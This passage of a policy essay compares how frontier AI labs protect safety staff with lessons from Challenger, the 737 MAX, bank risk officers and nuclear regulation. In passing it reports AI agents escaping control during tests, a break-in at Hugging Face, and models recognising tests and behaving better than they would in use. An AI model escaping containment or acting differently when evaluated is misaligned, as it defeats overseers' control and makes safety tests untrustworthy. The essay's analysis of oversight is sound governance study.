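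Talking to safety staff also matters more as the records grow. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and admitted that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. A safety researcher who already suspects something can point assessors to important logs they may otherwise miss.

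### Following one concern

Suppose a safety researcher discovers that the software monitoring a training run was off for nine hours. The company states in its framework that this software is always on. The model goes on sale in three weeks, and her manager tells her the gap doesn't matter.

A safety employee at Anthropic who was concerned about a gap in the logs could mention it to METR's staff as she would to a colleague. METR could look for the gap, ask the team about it and publish what it found. The concern might go no further if METR's six people were busy with something else, or if their report came out after the launch. METR also can't veto a release, so executives could read its finding and go ahead.

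At OpenAI, the same concern could be stopped at more points. METR's assessment covers one training run, and her concern might be about another. If she isn't on Apollo's list, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing the matter with her, and she might drop it rather than risk her job. If she persists, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence before it can publish what she said, and OpenAI can withhold records to protect security or intellectual property. Apollo can still report that it was unable to assess something, which would at least warn the board.

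She could instead write to the attorney general. SB 53 would probably protect her, because she is on the safety staff and would be reporting a breach of the framework. The state could demand documents that OpenAI might refuse to show an assessor. But California took four months to sue after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI would have launched her model long before a similar suit was filed. Her report would be more likely to affect a later release, either through a court order or because executives feared one.

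Knowing that she might report the gap could also change her manager's first answer. If he knows that METR may read the logs next week, he has a reason to repair the monitor today. If he did, nobody outside the lab would learn about the problem.

A safety employee's concern would lead to a decision fastest if it reached OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can already halt a release. An outside assessor could get it there by giving the committee unredacted findings before a launch. Among assessors, Transluce may come closest to examining the release decision itself. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

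## What do other industries show about safety staff under commercial pressure?

Spaceflight, aviation, banking and nuclear power employed safety staff long before AI companies did, and investigators have studied some of their failures in detail. Before the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters, the people responsible for safety had more formal power than most safety staff at a frontier lab have, but managers could still overrule their advice or penalize them for giving it.

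### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets for NASA, learned that Challenger was due to launch the next morning in near-freezing weather. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments, and the engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would move into place too slowly to hold back the burning gas.

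Their evidence was suggestive but limited. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), gas had blown past some seals and left thick black soot. But soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the parts, thought the damage from the cold flight was much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

According to the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA in a teleconference the evening before the launch not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto.

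Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague used a sketch and photographs to argue against the launch again. Boisjoly recalled no engineer arguing for it. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, then said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. NASA launched the next morning at 36°F, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven aboard.

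Lund later explained that NASA normally made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly. That evening he felt he had to show that it was not, and "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Boisjoly's thin evidence was enough to cast doubt on the launch's safety, but not to prove that the launch would fail. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines on safety cases put the burden of proof on the team that wants to continue training, just as NASA's procedures normally put it on those who wanted to launch.

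Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to him. He said the managers had considered tests in which O-rings sealed even after engineers cut large pieces out of them. The commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer".

The objection also never reached the officials with the final say. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched had he known of it, though he was speaking with hindsight. NASA's safety staff couldn't tell him, because nobody had invited them to the teleconference. At Marshall, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. Two of them worked part-time on the shuttle's reliability and quality,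 and their combined hours came to about a third of one full-time job.

### Had NASA stopped seeing the danger?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster because managers seemed to have broken the rules under pressure. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls finding in the archives that NASA had a clear decision-making structure and consistently followed it. She called what went wrong the "normalization of deviance". Her *NASA Revisited* (2006) describes how NASA accepted one O-ring anomaly, then more and more, until flying with damaged O-rings became routine.

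The commission found that the O-rings in these joints had one problem in the first nine flights and problems on more than half of the next 16. Nobody had assembled the data before the accident, though Marshall's head of reliability said that the pattern "just jumps off the page" once somebody does.

Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of the Challenger launch because the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing rules. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely.

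The commission emphasised misconduct and Vaughan emphasises habit, but their accounts overlap. The commission also wrote that managers had come to treat the faulty joint as an acceptable risk, and Vaughan accepts that production pressure directly affected the launch decision. Their explanations still call for different remedies. If managers overrode a danger they recognised, NASA needed to protect the engineers who objected. If people throughout the organisation had slowly grown used to the damage, an honest safety officer who attended every review might have grown used to it too.

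A fixed limit can help prevent the gradual acceptance of risk, but only if the people under pressure can't waive it. In 1985, after an O-ring failed to seal, Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on later launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and the officials above Marshall didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Before the aircraft entered service, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify that it met safety rules. The FAA delegated much of this work to Boeing employees called authorised representatives, who acted for the FAA but were paid and supervised by Boeing.

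This arrangement makes practical sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough specialists to replace them. AI labs can make a similar argument for testing their own models. But the representatives could approve or reject work on the regulator's behalf, which no employee of a frontier lab can do.

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. A regulatory requirement for pilots to train in simulators could have cost the company up to $400m in its contract with Southwest Airlines alone, according to CBS News. The chair of the House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, said that Boeing had agreed internally in 2013 never to discuss MCAS outside the company.

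Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, while the company was seeking certification. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee also found that a representative raised concerns inside Boeing that year but didn't pass them on to the FAA, and that Boeing made no adequate design change in response.

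The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, but the FAA also suspected undue pressure on these employees. Claims Journal (2020) cites a government watchdog's finding that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about the possible pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020. Such a letter opens an inquiry and doesn't establish wrongdoing.

Pressure on the representatives was only part of the explanation for the crashes. Boeing's engineers made poor technical assumptions, and a representative who felt free to object could still have missed a danger that others in the company hadn't disclosed. Boeing could also prevail over experts it didn't employ. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

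In December 2020 Congress made it illegal for a manufacturer's managers to interfere with authorised representatives, and gave the FAA the power to approve who held the job. Boeing also changed who supervised the representatives. In February 2024 an FAA-appointed expert panel reported that the new structure was better but still left room for retaliation, particularly in setting salaries and ranking staff for furloughs.

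### Banks with strong risk officers

Banks offer a better comparison than case studies of disasters, which can't show how often safety staff succeed because they leave out the accidents those staff prevented. Many banks have a chief risk officer, a post that most frontier labs' safety frameworks don't provide for, and the strength of the post varies from bank to bank.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. An earlier draft used the 74 largest publicly listed ones. They scored how each company organised its risk function on a risk management index. A company scores higher if it has a chief risk officer, if that officer is a senior executive and one of the five best paid, and if the officer's pay is high relative to the chief executive's. It also scores higher if the board's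 risk committee meets often and includes a director with banking experience.

Companies with a higher index before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, better operating results and share returns, and lower "tail risk", meaning that their shares fell less on the worst trading days. Over the whole period, companies with a higher index in one year tended to have lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets in the next. Companies that scored highly in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed, which the draft suggests as a possible explanation.

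Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk officers, which could make the officers look more effective than they are. Suppose that risk officers have no effect, and that a crash costs each of 20 cautious banks 5% of its value and each of 20 bold banks 15%. If 16 cautious banks and four bold ones have strong risk officers, those 20 banks lose 7% on average and the other 20 lose 13%. The officers would seem to have nearly halved the losses.

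Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out other explanations for the link between strong risk functions and lower risk. They controlled for size, profitability and the chief executive's financial incentives, and compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of a bank's long-standing caution. They still found the link when they used a statistical method that allows for past risk influencing how a bank organises its controls. But if a new chief executive promoted the risk officer and separately ordered the bank to take fewer risks, the promotion could still appear to have caused the drop in risk. The study is good evidence that strong risk functions and safer banks go together, and moderate evidence that strong risk functions make banks safer.

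Setting up a committee seems to do less. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* that establishing a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that such a committee can still be valuable, and many large banks had one before the law required it. A good committee might help a bank take the amount of risk it intended, even if that amount was high. An AI lab with an excellent safety committee could likewise take large risks if its board was willing to.

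### The nuclear rule on cost and schedule

Since 1970, a US federal rule (Appendix B to Part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations) has addressed commercial pressure on the staff who check the quality of a nuclear plant's safety-related equipment and work. These staff must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". They must also have the authority to identify problems and check that they are fixed, and direct access to whatever levels of management they need.

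The rule makes these staff's independence a legal duty of the company that holds the licence, though it doesn't give them the final decision on running the plant. If a nuclear operator put its quality inspectors under the manager responsible for finishing a repair on time, it would have to justify the change to its regulator, whereas a frontier lab can simply send a memo moving its safety department under the head of research.

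Even so, the rule did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The regulator had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to let the plant run until February. The regulator's inspector general later found that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced that decision.

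### What seems to protect safety staff?

NASA's history after Challenger is a useful test of what a reporting line can achieve. The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's top official, and NASA created one. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. Foam had struck its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had asked for satellite images of the damage, and managers had turned them down.

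According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the head of NASA's new safety office had never received direct authority over safety across the agency. Safety staff still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Government auditors had pointed this out in 1990, but NASA had not changed it. This kind of funding may let managers cut a safety team's budget even when they can't overrule its decisions.

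The power to stop work also needs to be assigned to a specific person or group. NASA told the board that any employee could halt an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this did not reflect reality. When everyone has this power, it is easy to leave it to someone else to use, and a junior engineer who uses it may have to explain the delay to her manager. In 2002 a task force had suggested that a launch require three "keys", held by NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety group. The safety group could then prevent a launch by withholding its approval. The board thought this arrangement imperfect but wanted an independent group with the authority to stop a launch.

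Thiokol had something like a veto over the Challenger launch in 1986, and its managers gave it up because they wanted to keep NASA's business. Anyone with such a power therefore needs protection from the people who want to launch. High pay can signal that a company takes its risk officer seriously, which is why Ellul and Yerramilli include it in their index, but it doesn't protect an officer whose next rise depends on the head of sales. Boeing's experience suggests that who sets the pay matters more than the amount.

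Giving safety staff access to the board helps most when middle managers keep bad news to themselves, as managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did and as happened with some warnings inside AI labs. It helps less if the directors already know about the danger and accept it. An outside regulator can then refuse permission, but the FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both gave way to companies they were supposed to oversee.

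None of these sources measures the effect of each protection separately, and the bank index combines several protections. I think the evidence best supports requiring a signature from a safety officer whose budget and pay the product side doesn't control. Reporting to the chief executive without those protections has the weakest record.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Companies in other industries can usually define what they are measuring. A bank counts its losses in dollars. Under aviation guidance, a failure likely to destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate that rate from how often individual parts fail. Nobody has an accepted way to calculate the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe, and the labs' capability tests don't provide one.

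A lab that copied a bank's risk department would therefore get less from it than a bank does. If a trader exceeds a loss limit, the risk officer can point to the number. An AI safety officer would often have to defend a judgement against an executive who could disagree in good faith, much as Boisjoly had to. That makes it more important to decide in advance whether the safety officer must prove that a system is dangerous or the executive must prove that it is safe.

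AI also has a short accident history. Ellul and Yerramilli could compare dozens of companies over 16 years that included a financial crisis. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and none has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale their frameworks describe. Past success is even weaker evidence of safety for these labs than it was for NASA, because NASA flew the same basic design each time, while each new AI model can have abilities that its predecessors lacked.

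The labs do have a growing record of smaller accidents, including the Hugging Face break-in and the dozens of occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during tests. These help engineers improve containment, but they are little help in estimating the chance that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon. They also create the danger Vaughan described, because if agents escape 80 times and do little harm, staff may start to treat an escape as routine.

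A good test result is less reassuring for an AI model than for a shuttle's O-ring, because the model may recognise the test and behave better than it would in use. An AI model can also do damage during internal tests, as happened at Hugging Face, while a shuttle is fairly safe before launch.

In other respects AI safety staff are better placed than NASA's engineers. Vaughan notes that the engineers had no readings from the O-rings during a flight and had to wait for the shuttle to return. A lab can record almost everything an agent does, repeat a test thousands of times and withdraw a model from its own servers within hours. When an executive asks a safety researcher to quantify her concern, she may be able to answer much better than Boisjoly could, if the lab gives her the computing power and time.
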